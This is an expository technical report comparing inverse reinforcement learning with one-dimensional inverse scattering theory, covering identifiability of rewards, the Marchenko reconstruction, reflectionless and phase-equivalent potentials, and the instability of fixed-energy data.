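# Inverse scattering and inverse reinforcement learning: when an agent's objective can be recovered from its behaviour

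## The two inverse problems and their terms

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent can be a taxi driver, a firm, an animal or a piece of software. The observer assumes that the agent is trying to maximize some quantity, called its reward, and tries to recover that reward from its choices. Inverse scattering is a similar problem from mathematical physics. A wave hits an object that physicists cannot see directly, and they try to reconstruct the object from the part of the wave that comes back.

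Both are inverse problems, which means inferring a hidden cause from its observed effects. The matching forward problems are to predict behaviour from a known reward, or the echo from a known object. Machida (2024), in *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods*, gives X-ray tomography, oil prospecting and the estimation of a blast furnace's inner temperature from outside readings as further examples. This report compares the reward and wave problems because their results differ so much. For waves on a line, theorems specify exactly which measurements leave only one possible object, whereas someone who observed all of an agent's behaviour for ever would usually still have many candidate rewards.

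### The agent

The standard model of an agent that makes decisions over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

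A policy π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent takes action a in state s. The value function v(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from state s onwards:

v(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

An agent that maximises this sum typically has one best action in each state and takes it every time. This makes the agent hard to learn from, because its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. For example, a driver who always takes the better route will choose it whether it saves a minute or an hour, so an observer can't tell which. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) also note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that such an agent's choices do not vary smoothly with the reward.

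Much of the theory therefore works with an entropy-regularised agent, which chooses better actions more often but not always. This agent adds a bonus λH to the reward at every step. Here H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions, and the temperature λ > 0 sets how much that counts. Its value function includes the bonuses. Write

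Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s'), summed over the next states s',

for the reward of an action now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The agent's best policy is then the softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), summed over all actions b.

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0. The agent takes the better one about 73% of the time at λ = 1, 98% at λ = 0.25 and 52% at λ = 10. These frequencies give information about how much better one action is than another, which a perfect maximiser's choices do not.

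An observer can learn such a policy by counting. If every state keeps recurring, the fraction of visits to state s on which the agent takes action a converges to π(a | s), and the transition probabilities can be estimated the same way. Cao and colleagues therefore set estimation aside and assume the observer knows the exact policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. They then ask whether these determine the reward. In the theory, "watching everything an agent does" means having all this information, which is much more than any observer has in practice.

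### Where the question came from

The engineer Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem for control systems in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). A control law is the rule by which a device such as an autopilot turns readings into corrections. Kalman set out to find all the performance measures for which a given law is the best possible, so he allowed for several answers from the start. His complete solution covers only the case where the system and the law are linear and do not change over time, the costs are quadratic, the state is measurable, and there is a single control variable. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit Boyd and co-workers with treating the general linear-quadratic case in 1994.

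Economists came to the problem through statistical models of choice. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to choices with later consequences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how closely that work agrees with the later machine-learning work, including in its use of the softmax rule. The two fields explain the noise in behaviour differently. In the economic model a person always takes the action she likes best, but her reward depends partly on passing circumstances that she can see and the observer cannot. If those circumstances follow an extreme value distribution (a standard bell-like curve with one long tail), her choices follow the softmax formula exactly from the observer's point of view. So the same record of behaviour can come from an agent that values variety for its own sake or from one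 that always takes the action it likes best.

In machine learning the problem dates from a three-page extended abstract by Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first treatment for Markov decision processes. They described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer who has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. All three faced a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of rewards fits the observations. For instance, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour by a perfect maximiser. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies, and they presented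 this choice as a heuristic.

The methods are useful despite degeneracy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and co-workers (2024) used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. This improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. A navigation service that only has to suggest good routes on the present roads can use a reward that produces them, whether or not it is the travellers' actual reward.

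### The wave

The simplest setting for scattering is a line. A wave ψ(x) with wave number k (a larger k means a shorter wavelength) obeys the one-dimensional Schrödinger equation

−ψ'' + q(x)ψ = k²ψ,

where ψ'' is the second derivative of ψ. The function q(x) is the potential, the hidden object that deflects the wave. The equation comes from quantum mechanics, where ψ describes a particle with energy k². Aktosun (2009), in *Inverse Scattering Transform and the Theory of Solitons*, requires q to be real and to die away quickly on both sides, so that the integral of (1 + |x|)|q(x)| over the whole line is finite. Far out, where q has faded, the solutions are then combinations of e^(ikx), a wave running to the right, and e^(−ikx), a wave running to the left.

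Send a wave in from the right. Part of it bounces off the potential and part passes through:

far to the right: e^(−ikx) + R(k) e^(ikx)

far to the left: T(k) e^(−ikx)

The reflection coefficient R(k) is the ratio of the reflected wave to the incoming one, and the transmission coefficient T(k) is the ratio of the transmitted wave to the incoming one. Both are complex numbers. The size of R(k) gives the strength of the reflected wave, and its angle gives the shift in the position of the crests. Since a real potential absorbs nothing, |R(k)|² + |T(k)|² = 1.

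A potential can also trap waves as bound states. A bound state is a solution with energy −κ² that dies away in both directions, and each one has a positive norming constant that fixes its scale. The scattering data consist of the reflection coefficient at all wave numbers, the bound-state energies and the norming constants. These data determine the potential uniquely, as Aktosun states, and the Marchenko method recovers q(x) from them by solving an integral equation.

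For most agents, the correspondence between reward and potential, and between policy and echo, is only an analogy. The physicist knows the law that the wave obeys, while the observer of an agent has to assume a decision rule, meaning the map from a reward to behaviour, and may assume the wrong one. For one class of agents the correspondence is exact, because the agent's penalty for being at a place enters a Schrödinger equation where q(x) stands. Recovering that penalty therefore means recovering a potential, though the observer may not have the kind of data that the scattering theorems need.

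### Existence, uniqueness, stability and prior knowledge

A problem is well-posed under the mathematician Jacques Hadamard's test if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. For inverse problems, we must also ask what the observer needs to know before starting.

Existence is usually the smallest concern, because the data came from some real cause, and Machida notes that people often assume it. For softmax agents, a suitable reward exists for any policy π that gives every action some probability. An entropy-regularised agent with the reward r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) follows exactly that policy. An observer can therefore fit a reward perfectly to a machine that has no goals and draws its actions from a fixed table, so a perfect fit is no evidence of goals.

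Uniqueness, which statisticians and economists call identifiability, means that only one candidate produces the observed data, even when the data are perfect. In practice this needs a little slack. Add 5 to the reward of every action in every state, with γ = 0.9. Every Q-value rises by 5/(1 − γ) = 50, the common factor cancels from the top and bottom of the softmax rule, and the policy stays as it was. No observation of behaviour could detect the change. Nor would it matter, because the cancellation works for any transition probabilities, so the two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment of this kind. Rewards that differ by a constant form an equivalence class, and "unique up to a constant" means that the data single out one such class. (The example assumes a process that never ends. If the agent could quit, a bonus of 5 for every step would be a reason to stay.)

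Machida illustrates stability with a tank of contaminated water. The tank holds 10,000 kilolitres, and 200 kilolitres flow in and leak out each day. The inflow carries 120 becquerels per litre, and the tank starts at 24. An observer who knows neither the inflow rate nor its contamination measures the tank after one day and again after two, and records the relative increases A₁ and A₂. The relative excess of the inflow's contamination over the tank's starting level is then x = A₁²/(2A₁ − A₂). The exact values, 0.079205 and 0.15684, give the correct answer, x = 4. Readings of 0.0791 and 0.158, each off by less than one per cent, give 31.28 instead, which puts the inflow at about 775 becquerels per litre. The answer changes so much because the denominator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the readings is a large fraction of it. The problem is still identifiable,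 because exact readings allow only one answer.

According to *Integral geometry and unique continuation principles* (2021), most inverse problems that go wrong do so through a lack of stability. Inferring a reward tends to fail one step earlier, through a lack of uniqueness. That is worse, because better instruments would solve the tank problem, but no amount of extra precision helps an observer choose between two rewards that produce identical behaviour.

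The observer also needs some prior knowledge. It generally makes an inverse problem easier, and much of it is so routine that it goes unnoticed. For the uniqueness statement, Aktosun assumes a real potential that fades at a distance. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the discount factor, the temperature and that the agent is entropy-regularised. When the agents are people, the observer must also know what those people believe about the consequences of their actions. Economists usually assume that these beliefs are correct, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption.

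### When a reward that fits predicts the wrong thing

An observer who only wants to copy an agent in its present environment can use any reward that fits the agent's behaviour, but rewards that fit equally well there can predict different behaviour when the environment changes.

Suppose a driver reaches a junction where the left road leads to her office and the right road to a park, and she turns left 98% of the time. One reward that fits her behaviour gives her something for reaching the office. Another is the λ log π reward from above, which amounts to a liking for left turns. If roadworks then swap the two destinations, the first reward predicts that she will turn right 98% of the time, while the second predicts that she will keep turning left, which now takes her to the park. The second reward predicts the same behaviour under any transition probabilities because its value function is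 zero in every state, so changing where a turn leads doesn't change the value of making it.

Economists know this danger as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when policy shifts, so statistical patterns observed under an old policy are a poor guide to behaviour under a new one. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical relation between inflation and unemployment that governments treated as a stable trade-off they could exploit. The remedy was to estimate people's preferences, which should stay the same when policy changes, and to predict their new behaviour from those. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and co-workers (2022) instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute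 how owners would respond to tax changes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

That cure works only if the preferences are correct, so Cao and colleagues apply the critique to inferred rewards too. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from city traffic. If that reward combines what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in town and fail on country roads. However, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) showed that for certain changes in circumstances, every reward that fits the old behaviour gives the same forecast, so an observer who cares only about those changes doesn't need the true reward.

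## How a potential is rebuilt from reflected waves

The proof that scattering data determine a potential uniquely also gives a method for computing the potential, and the only equation to solve is linear. Mathematicians usually name the method after Marchenko, or after Faddeev and Marchenko. Many authors add Gelfand and Levitan, but Aktosun calls this a misnomer because the Gelfand-Levitan method solves a different integral equation and starts from different data.

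### What the method requires of the potential

The earlier requirement that q be real and (1 + |x|)|q(x)| have a finite integral is called the Faddeev condition. It allows potentials that fall off like 1/|x|³ but excludes those that fall off like 1/x².

The factor |x| keeps the number of bound states finite. A well of fixed area can trap more waves the wider it is, so a bound on the area alone would not be enough. *On the determinant formula in the inverse scattering procedure* (Bastille and Rybkin, 2011) gives an upper bound of 1 + ∫|x||q(x)|dx on the number of bound states for a potential confined to the right half of the line. The condition excludes systems such as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, as Dunajski (2026) points out in *Integrable systems*. But it can't be loosened much, because according to *Scattering theory with finite-gap backgrounds* (2012), the potentials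 that satisfy it form the largest class for which the forward and inverse problems both stay within the class.

### From the potential to its data

Suppose first that q is known. Two solutions of the Schrödinger equation, the Jost solutions, then supply all the data. One of them, f(k, x), becomes the pure right-moving wave e^(ikx) far to the right. The other, g(k, x), becomes the pure left-moving wave e^(−ikx) far to the left. For real k ≠ 0, every solution is a combination of f(k, x) and f(−k, x), and so g is too:

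T(k) g(k, x) = f(−k, x) + R(k) f(k, x).

This scattering relation combines the incoming, reflected and transmitted waves in one formula. To find R and T for a given q, one can start from g on the far left, solve the equation across the potential, and see what mixture of waves results on the far right.

Dunajski derives the rule |R|² + |T|² = 1 from the same solutions. If u and v both solve the equation with the same k, then uv' − vu' has the same value at every x, because its derivative uv'' − vu'' is zero. When u is the wave in the experiment and v is its complex conjugate, this value is 2ik|T|² on the far left and 2ik(1 − |R|²) on the far right, so |T|² = 1 − |R|². T(k) cannot be zero when k ≠ 0, since f(k, x) and f(−k, x) are independent and no combination of the form f(−k, x) + R f(k, x) can vanish. The reconstruction relies on the consequence that |R(k)| < 1 for k ≠ 0, which means that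 no potential of this kind reflects any such wave completely.

The same formulas give the bound states when the wave number is imaginary. If k = iκ with κ > 0, the energy k² is −κ². On the far left, g then behaves like e^(κx) and decays to zero. On the far right, it generally contains a growing part, e^(κx)/T(iκ), and the wave stays trapped only if that part vanishes. Bound states therefore occur exactly at the values k = iκₙ where T becomes infinite (its poles).

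At each of these values f and g are multiples of each other, so f dies away on both sides. The norming constant is

cₙ = [∫ f(iκₙ, x)² dx]^(−1/2), integrated over the whole line.

Since f always has the same tail on the right, e^(−κₙx), its total size depends on where most of the wave lies. Moving the whole potential a distance a to the right multiplies the norming constant cₙ by e^(κₙa), so cₙ carries information about the potential's position.

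The remaining quantities follow from R and the κₙ. Aktosun gives the formula for the transmission coefficient:

T(k) = Π (k + iκₙ)/(k − iκₙ) · exp[ (1/2πi) ∫ log(1 − |R(s)|²)/(s − k − i0) ds ].

For real k, i0 means the limit from complex values just above the real line. |R| determines |T| on the real line, and the bound states determine the poles of T. Together these fix the phase of T. The reflection coefficient for waves sent in from the left is then −R*T/T*, where the star marks the complex conjugate. If the bound-state energies are known and reflection has been measured from one side at every real k, there is no need to measure it from the other side.

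### From the data back to the potential

The inverse problem takes three steps. Combine the data into a single function F:

F(s) = Σ cₙ² e^(−κₙs) + (1/2π) ∫ R(k) e^(iks) dk.

Solve the Marchenko equation for K(x, y), where y > x:

K(x, y) + F(x + y) + ∫ₓ^∞ K(x, z) F(z + y) dz = 0.

Then read off the potential:

q(x) = −2 d/dx K(x, x).

The integral in F is a Fourier transform, which adds up the echoes at all wave numbers to give the echo of one sharp pulse. Moving the potential a distance a to the right multiplies R(k) by e^(−2ika). This shifts the echo by 2a, because the pulse's path is shorter by a in each direction. The potential at x therefore depends most on F near 2x.

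The function K links the data to the potential because it describes how q distorts a wave. Egorova, Gladka and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse scattering theory for Schrödinger operators with steplike potentials*, write the Jost solution as

f(k, x) = e^(ikx) + ∫ₓ^∞ K(x, y) e^(iky) dy.

This is the free wave plus a correction made of other free waves. The weights K(x, y) are real and do not depend on k, so the same K works for every wave number. Substituting the formula into the Schrödinger equation gives K(x, x) = ½∫ₓ^∞ q(s)ds, half the area under the potential to the right of x. Differentiating this area gives back q, which explains the last step of the recipe.

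Egorova and colleagues derive the Marchenko equation for K from the scattering relation. They subtract e^(−ikx) from both sides, multiply by e^(iky)/2π and integrate over all real k. On the right-hand side, the difference f(−k, x) − e^(−ikx) contributes K(x, y). The echo R(k)f(k, x) contributes the reflection part of F twice, once on its own and once under the integral with K. On the left-hand side, the integrand extends to complex k with positive imaginary part, where its only singularities are the poles of T. The integral therefore reduces to a sum with one term for each bound state, and these terms supply the rest of F.

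When there are no bound states, the left-hand side is zero. Physically, this means that when a pulse travels in from the right at unit speed, nothing happens at x before it arrives.

For a weak potential without bound states, F and K are both small, so the integral in the Marchenko equation is a product of small quantities and hardly matters. Leaving it out gives K(x, y) ≈ −F(x + y) and

q(x) ≈ 2 d/dx F(2x).

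In this approximation, the potential is the slope of the reflected signal. The integral corrects for waves that bounce more than once inside the potential before they return.

### Why only one potential fits

For each x, the Marchenko equation is a linear equation for K as a function of y. If it had two solutions, their difference h would satisfy

h(y) + ∫ₓ^∞ F(y + z) h(z) dz = 0.

Egorova and colleagues multiply this by h(y), integrate, and rewrite the result in terms of the Fourier transform ĥ(k). The bound states contribute terms of the form cₙ² times a square, which cannot be negative. The reflection term can be negative, but its size is at most ∫|R(k)||ĥ(k)|²dk. What is left is

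∫ (1 − |R(k)|)|ĥ(k)|² dk ≤ 0.

Since |R(k)| < 1 for every k ≠ 0, this forces h to be zero. So the equation has at most one solution, and for an equation of this type, that guarantees a solution exists.

The uniqueness theorem follows directly. If two potentials meet the Faddeev condition and have the same reflection coefficient, bound-state energies and norming constants, they have the same F. Their K functions then solve the same Marchenko equation, so the K functions are equal, and so are the potentials. Unlike a reward, the potential cannot be shifted by a constant, because adding a nonzero constant to q would stop it from decaying to zero at large distances. The Borg-Marchenko theorem is a counterpart for measurements made at a boundary.

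### One bound state, worked through

The simplest example has no reflection at any wave number and one bound state, with energy −κ² and norming constant c. Then F(s) = c²e^(−κs), and the Marchenko equation becomes

K(x, y) + c²e^(−κ(x+y)) + c²e^(−κy) ∫ₓ^∞ K(x, z) e^(−κz) dz = 0.

Both terms after K(x, y) depend on y only through e^(−κy), so K must have the form A(x)e^(−κy). The integral is then A(x)e^(−2κx)/(2κ). After dividing by e^(−κy), an ordinary equation for A(x) remains:

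A(x) + c²e^(−κx) + A(x) c²e^(−2κx)/(2κ) = 0.

Solving it and setting y = x gives

K(x, x) = −c²e^(−2κx) / [1 + (c²/2κ)e^(−2κx)],

and differentiating gives the potential:

q(x) = −2κ² sech²(κx + log(√(2κ)/c)).

Here sech u = 2/(e^u + e^(−u)), which peaks at 1 when u = 0. The potential is a smooth well of depth 2κ². Doubling κ makes it four times as deep and half as wide. The norming constant c changes only the position of the well's centre, x₀ = (1/κ) log(c/√(2κ)).

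With κ = 1 and c = √2, the well is q(x) = −2 sech²x, centred at 0. Changing c to √2·e³ moves the centre to 3 and leaves the shape the same. Both wells have R = 0, so an observer who measures only the reflected waves cannot tell them apart.

We can check the answer for the well at x = 0. The formula for K gives K(x, x) = tanh x − 1, which equals −1 there. The area under q to the right of 0 is −2, so this is half the area, as required. The Jost solution at k = i is ½ sech x. Its square integrates to ½, so the norming constant is (½)^(−1/2) = √2, the value we started with.

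Without the integral in the Marchenko equation, the recipe would give q(x) ≈ −8e^(−2x) in this example. That is nearly right at x = 2, on the edge of the well, where it gives −0.147 and the true value is −0.141. At the centre it gives −8, which is four times the true value of −2.

A wave that crosses this well comes out at full strength, since |T(k)| = 1. The well still shifts the wave's crests by an amount that depends on k, because T(k) = (k + i)/(k − i). But T is the same wherever the well sits, so also measuring T would not reveal the well's position.

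### The determinant formula

The reconstruction also fits into one line. Let M_x be the operator that takes a function h on the positive half-line to ∫₀^∞ F(2x + y + z)h(z)dz. Bastille and Rybkin give the formula

q(x) = −2 d²/dx² log det(1 + M_x).

Solving a finite system of linear equations involves the determinant of its matrix, and the Marchenko equation is like such a system with infinitely many unknowns. The derivative of log det(1 + M_x) is K(x, x), so the formula agrees with the recipe above. But the determinant of an infinite system may not exist. It does if M_x is trace class (roughly, if its entries are small enough in total), but Bastille and Rybkin do not know whether this holds for every potential that meets the Faddeev condition. The Marchenko equation does not require this determinant to exist.

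When R = 0 and there are N bound states, the determinant reduces to that of an ordinary N × N matrix. Its entry in row j and column l is

cⱼ² e^(−(κⱼ+κₗ)x)/(κⱼ + κₗ), plus 1 if j = l.

Take two bound states with κ₁ = 1, κ₂ = 2, c₁² = 6 and c₂² = 12. The determinant is

1 + 3e^(−2x) + 3e^(−4x) + e^(−6x) = (1 + e^(−2x))³.

For the single well at 0 it was 1 + e^(−2x). The logarithm is now three times as large, so the potential is too: q(x) = −6 sech²x. This well is three times as deep as the earlier one and just as wide. It traps two waves instead of one and also reflects nothing. Other norming constants with the same two energies would give a well of a different shape, so when there are several bound states, the norming constants affect the shape as well as the position.

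### Which data can occur at all

In *The inverse scattering problem for the matrix Schrödinger equation*, Aktosun and Weder (2017) separate four aspects of inverse scattering problems: existence, uniqueness, construction and characterisation. Characterising the data means identifying exactly which data come from some potential in the class. They consider this step to be usually the hardest of the four, because it includes settling existence and uniqueness in both directions.

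For the whole line, Egorova and colleagues give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. When the potential fades on both sides, the main demands are these:

- R(−k) is the complex conjugate of R(k), which makes F and therefore q real.
- R is continuous, |R(k)| < 1 for every k ≠ 0, and R fades at least as fast as 1/|k| when |k| is large.
- At k = 0, either |R(0)| < 1 or R(0) = −1. In the second case T(k) goes to zero in proportion to k.
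- The integral of (1 + s)|F'(s)| over positive s is finite, and the corresponding function for waves from the left meets the same condition over negative s.

The last requirement nearly restates the Faddeev condition, since q(x) is roughly 4F'(2x). It has to hold on both sides because F controls the potential's decay only on the right. Egorova and colleagues rebuild one potential from the right-hand data and another from the left-hand data, and prove that the two are the same. The norming constants can be any positive numbers.

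These conditions rule out many functions that seem plausible as reflection coefficients. No potential in the class reflects half the amplitude of every wave, because R must approach zero at large k. None reflects waves completely over a band of wavelengths, and none has R(0) = +1.

A subtler case is an infinitely thin barrier of strength b > 0 at x = 0, for which R(k) = b/(2ik − b). This R is continuous and decays like 1/|k|, and its absolute value is below 1 except at k = 0, where R = −1. But its F is −(b/2)e^(bs/2) for negative s and zero for positive s, so it jumps at s = 0. The slope of F therefore has an infinite spike there, which is the barrier itself and not a function of the kind the theorem allows.

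Faddeev treated the inverse problem rigorously in 1964 but missed the importance of how R and T behave at k = 0. Marchenko gave a complete solution in 1977. Deift and Trubowitz solved the problem in 1979 for potentials that decay somewhat faster, and showed by a counterexample that some condition at k = 0 is necessary. *Scattering theory with finite-gap backgrounds* describes such a counterexample, in which data that met all the earlier conditions led to a potential that did not decay as required on one side.

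If a reflection coefficient breaks the conditions, no potential in the class produced it, so measurements can show that the wave model is wrong. An observer of behaviour has no such test, because the reward λ log π fits any softmax policy.

### Where the name "transform" comes from

The reconstruction became famous for solving a problem about water. The Korteweg-de Vries equation,

uₜ − 6uuₓ + uₓₓₓ = 0,

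describes surface waves in a long, narrow, shallow canal. The subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to time t and position x. The term uuₓ makes the equation nonlinear, so adding two solutions does not give a third, and until 1967 nobody could solve it for a general starting shape except numerically.

In 1967 Gardner, Greene, Kruskal and Miura treated the starting shape u(x, 0) of a canal wave as the potential in a Schrödinger equation, although such waves have nothing to do with quantum mechanics. As u changes according to the Korteweg-de Vries equation, its scattering data change in a simple way. The bound-state energies stay fixed, R(k) is multiplied by e^(8ik³t), and cₙ is multiplied by e^(4κₙ³t). To find u at a later time t, one computes the scattering data of the starting shape, multiplies R(k) and cₙ by these factors, and solves the Marchenko equation.

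The Fourier transform solves linear equations in the same way. It splits the starting shape into pure waves, lets each evolve separately, and adds them up. In the Korteweg-de Vries equation without its nonlinear term, a pure wave with wave number 2k acquires the factor e^(8ik³t), exactly as R(k) does. Ablowitz, Kaup, Newell and Segur made the comparison in the title of a 1974 paper that Aktosun cites, *The inverse scattering transform-Fourier analysis for nonlinear problems*.

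For the well with κ = 1 and c = √2, the norming constant grows as √2·e^(4t). This puts the well's centre at x = 4t, so it travels to the right at speed 4 without changing shape. At t = ¾ it reaches x = 3, where the norming constant is √2·e³. This kind of travelling pulse is called a soliton. Each bound state contributes one, with speed 4κₙ², and solitons emerge from collisions with their shapes unchanged but their positions shifted. The well −6 sech²x, for example, separates into two solitons with speeds 4 and 16. R remains zero throughout, so an observer with only the reflection coefficient could not detect the motion.

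## When reflection data fit more than one potential

Experiments rarely supply all the scattering data that the uniqueness theorem requires. Norming constants are the hardest to get. Bastille and Rybkin know of no physical meaning for these constants and write that they are not available in practice. When some of the data is missing, several potentials can fit the same measurements.

### Reflection without the bound states

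R(k) alone determines the potential only if there are no bound states. If R(k) = 0 at every wave number, the potential may be zero everywhere, or it may be the well −2κ² sech²(κ(x − x₀)) from the one-bound-state example, with any centre x₀ and any κ > 0, including κ = 10, which makes the well 200 deep.

More bound states give more invisible wells. A reflectionless potential with n bound states has n energies and n norming constants, as *Inverse scattering for reflectionless Schrödinger operators with integrable potentials* (2020) sets out, and R = 0 fixes none of them. Sukumar (2018), in *Phase equivalent potentials, Complex coordinates and Supersymmetric Quantum Mechanics*, writes the symmetric ones as

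q(x) = −4 Σ κⱼ ψⱼ(x)²,

where ψⱼ is the bound state with energy −κⱼ², scaled so that its square integrates to 1. No term is ever positive, so none of these potentials repels anywhere. If the κⱼ are 1, 2, …, N, the sum is −N(N+1) sech² x, with a central depth of 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on.

Measuring the transmitted wave as well would give κ, and therefore the depth and width of a single well, but still not its position.

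### Phase-equivalent potentials

Missing norming constants cause trouble in nuclear physics too, where experimenters fire one particle at another and try to infer the force between them. If the force depends only on the distance x between the particles, the wave splits into parts with angular momentum number l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each part obeys the one-dimensional Schrödinger equation on x > 0, with ψ(0) = 0 and an extra term l(l+1)/x² in the potential. Nothing can pass through to the other side, so the whole wave returns, and the only thing left to measure is how far its crests have moved. Far out the wave is proportional to

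sin(kx − lπ/2 + δ(k)),

and δ(k) is the phase shift. Adding π to δ only flips the sign of the wave, so an experiment gives δ up to a multiple of π. Two potentials are phase-equivalent if their phase shifts agree in this sense at every energy.

Valentine Bargmann published examples of different potentials that fit the same scattering data in 1949. Sukumar gives a stark example for l = 0, the well −6 sech² x and the barrier 6/sinh² x. The well attracts everywhere and has one bound state, while the barrier repels everywhere and has none. Yet the barrier's phase shift is −arctan k − arctan(k/2), and the well's is the same plus π.

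Physicists now build such families with supersymmetric transformations, an algebraic method that Edward Witten adapted from particle theory. One transformation changes the potential and multiplies the scattering data by a simple fraction in k. According to Baye, Sparenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Single- and coupled-channel radial inverse scattering with supersymmetric transformations*, certain pairs of transformations leave the scattering data as they were and change only the bound states. The combined effect of a pair is

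q_new(x) = q(x) − 2 d²/dx² log[β + ∫ₓ^∞ φ(t)² dt],

where φ solves the Schrödinger equation at a chosen negative energy and dies away at large x, and β is a free number.

Let φ be the bound state of the well −6 sech² x, again scaled so that its square integrates to 1. The integral is then 1 − tanh³ x. Setting β = −1 removes the bound state and produces Sukumar's barrier. Any positive β keeps the bound state at its old energy and changes only its norming constant. With β = 0.1, the norming constant grows by a factor of √11, about 3.3, and the depth at x = 1 drops from 2.52 to 0.99. The phase shift stays the same at every energy.

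Counting bound states from the phase shift doesn't distinguish Sukumar's two potentials either. For well-behaved potentials with l = 0, between zero and infinite energy, δ falls by π times the number of bound states (Levinson's theorem). It falls by π for both of Sukumar's potentials. The barrier produces this fall without a bound state because it rises like 6/x² near the centre, so an observer can rely on the count only after ruling out such singular potentials.

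Bozet and Sparenberg (2025), in *Unified Wronskian formulation of inverse scattering with supersymmetric quantum mechanics*, replaced the integral in the formula with a Wronskian, a determinant made of functions and their derivatives. They applied it to a neutron and a proton with parallel spins. At low energies the measured phase shift follows −arctan(k/0.9090) − arctan(k/0.2315), with k in inverse femtometres, which has the same form as Sukumar's. Their formula gives every potential with this phase shift and one bound state, whose energy and norming constant can both be chosen freely. One set of examples in the paper has κ = 1, a binding energy of about 41 MeV, while the deuteron, the real bound state of a neutron and a proton, has a binding energy of 2.225 MeV.

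Fixing the energy at the deuteron's value still leaves a family of potentials with one free parameter. Bozet and Sparenberg identify only one of them, the Eckart potential, as physical. It also has the shortest range, and all the others have long tails that fall off as e^(−2κx) with κ = 0.2315.

When their spins are opposite, the neutron and proton have no bound state, but some physicists use deep "Moscow potentials" that do have one. They do this to approximate the effect of the rule that prevents the quarks inside the two particles from occupying the same state. The fictitious state's energy and norming constant can help one potential fit several values of l at once. Bozet and Sparenberg wrote down the whole family of potentials for this case too, but its determinant involves eight functions, and neither symbolic nor numerical methods could evaluate it reliably.

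### One energy instead of all

An experiment at a single energy can still measure many phase shifts, one for each l. In principle, the full set determines a potential that is spherically symmetric, square-integrable and zero beyond some radius, as Ramm proved in 1999. A subset of the l values is enough if the sum of 1/l over the subset is infinite, as it is for the even numbers or the primes.

In practice, very different potentials can be almost impossible to tell apart. Ramm and Gutman, in *Piecewise-Constant Positive Potentials with Practically the Same Fixed-Energy Phase Shifts*, showed that this can happen even with purely repulsive potentials. Physicists had already seen such pairs among potentials that switch between attraction and repulsion, but some had guessed that purely repulsive ones could be told apart. Ramm and Gutman's reference potential has four shells, each 0.5 thick, with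 values 7.2, 4.5, 7.2 and 4.5 from the centre outwards, and is zero beyond x = 2. They computed its phase shifts at k = 3 and searched for other potentials with nearly the same shifts, allowing at most six shells and values between 0 and 9. They drew 10,000 random candidates, kept the best 1% and improved each by a local search, merging neighbouring shells where this barely changed the fit.

They report three potentials whose phase shifts for l = 1 to 20 differ from the reference by a relative error of 9.4, 6.2 and 3.3 parts in 100,000. The closest match has these values:

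| Distance from centre | Closest match |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.867 | 5.95 |
| 0.867 to 0.986 | 0.10 |
| 0.986 to 1.435 | 7.92 |
| 1.435 to 1.996 | 4.61 |

At x = 0.9 it has almost no potential, where the reference has 4.5.

This is possible because the phase shifts shrink quickly as the angular momentum l increases. Waves with large l pass too far from the centre for the target to affect them much. For the reference potential, δ is −0.22 at l = 0, −0.0018 at l = 7 and about −10⁻²⁰ at l = 20. Ramm's theorem uses infinitely many of these shifts, including those too small for any instrument to measure.

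Airapetyan, Ramm and Smirnova (1999) showed in *Example of Two Different Potentials* how much the tiny phase shifts matter. They took a potential with ten shells, kept its first five phase shifts and changed the next five by amounts of order 10⁻⁵. The potential that fits the altered phase shifts has a value of −2.42 in the innermost shell, compared with 0.69 in the original.

None of these examples contradicts Ramm's theorem, because the phase shifts do differ and exact data would separate the potentials. The fixed-energy problem is identifiable but badly unstable. With phase-equivalent potentials, by contrast, perfect instruments would not help. (Reward recovery can also be badly conditioned where the reward is unique.)

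### How much precision buys

Stefanov proved in 1990 that the fixed-energy error does go to zero as the data improve. Isaev (2010), in *Exponential instability in the inverse scattering problem on the energy interval*, gives the result for sufficiently smooth, bounded potentials in three dimensions that vanish outside a fixed ball:

largest difference between the potentials ≤ C (log 1/ε)^(−p), with 0 < p < 1.

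Here ε is the difference between the two sets of scattering data, measured with heavy weight on high angular momenta. The logarithm makes this guarantee very weak. At p = ½, halving the bound requires reducing ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²⁰. Even at p = 1, just outside the proven range, ε would have to fall to 10⁻¹⁰.

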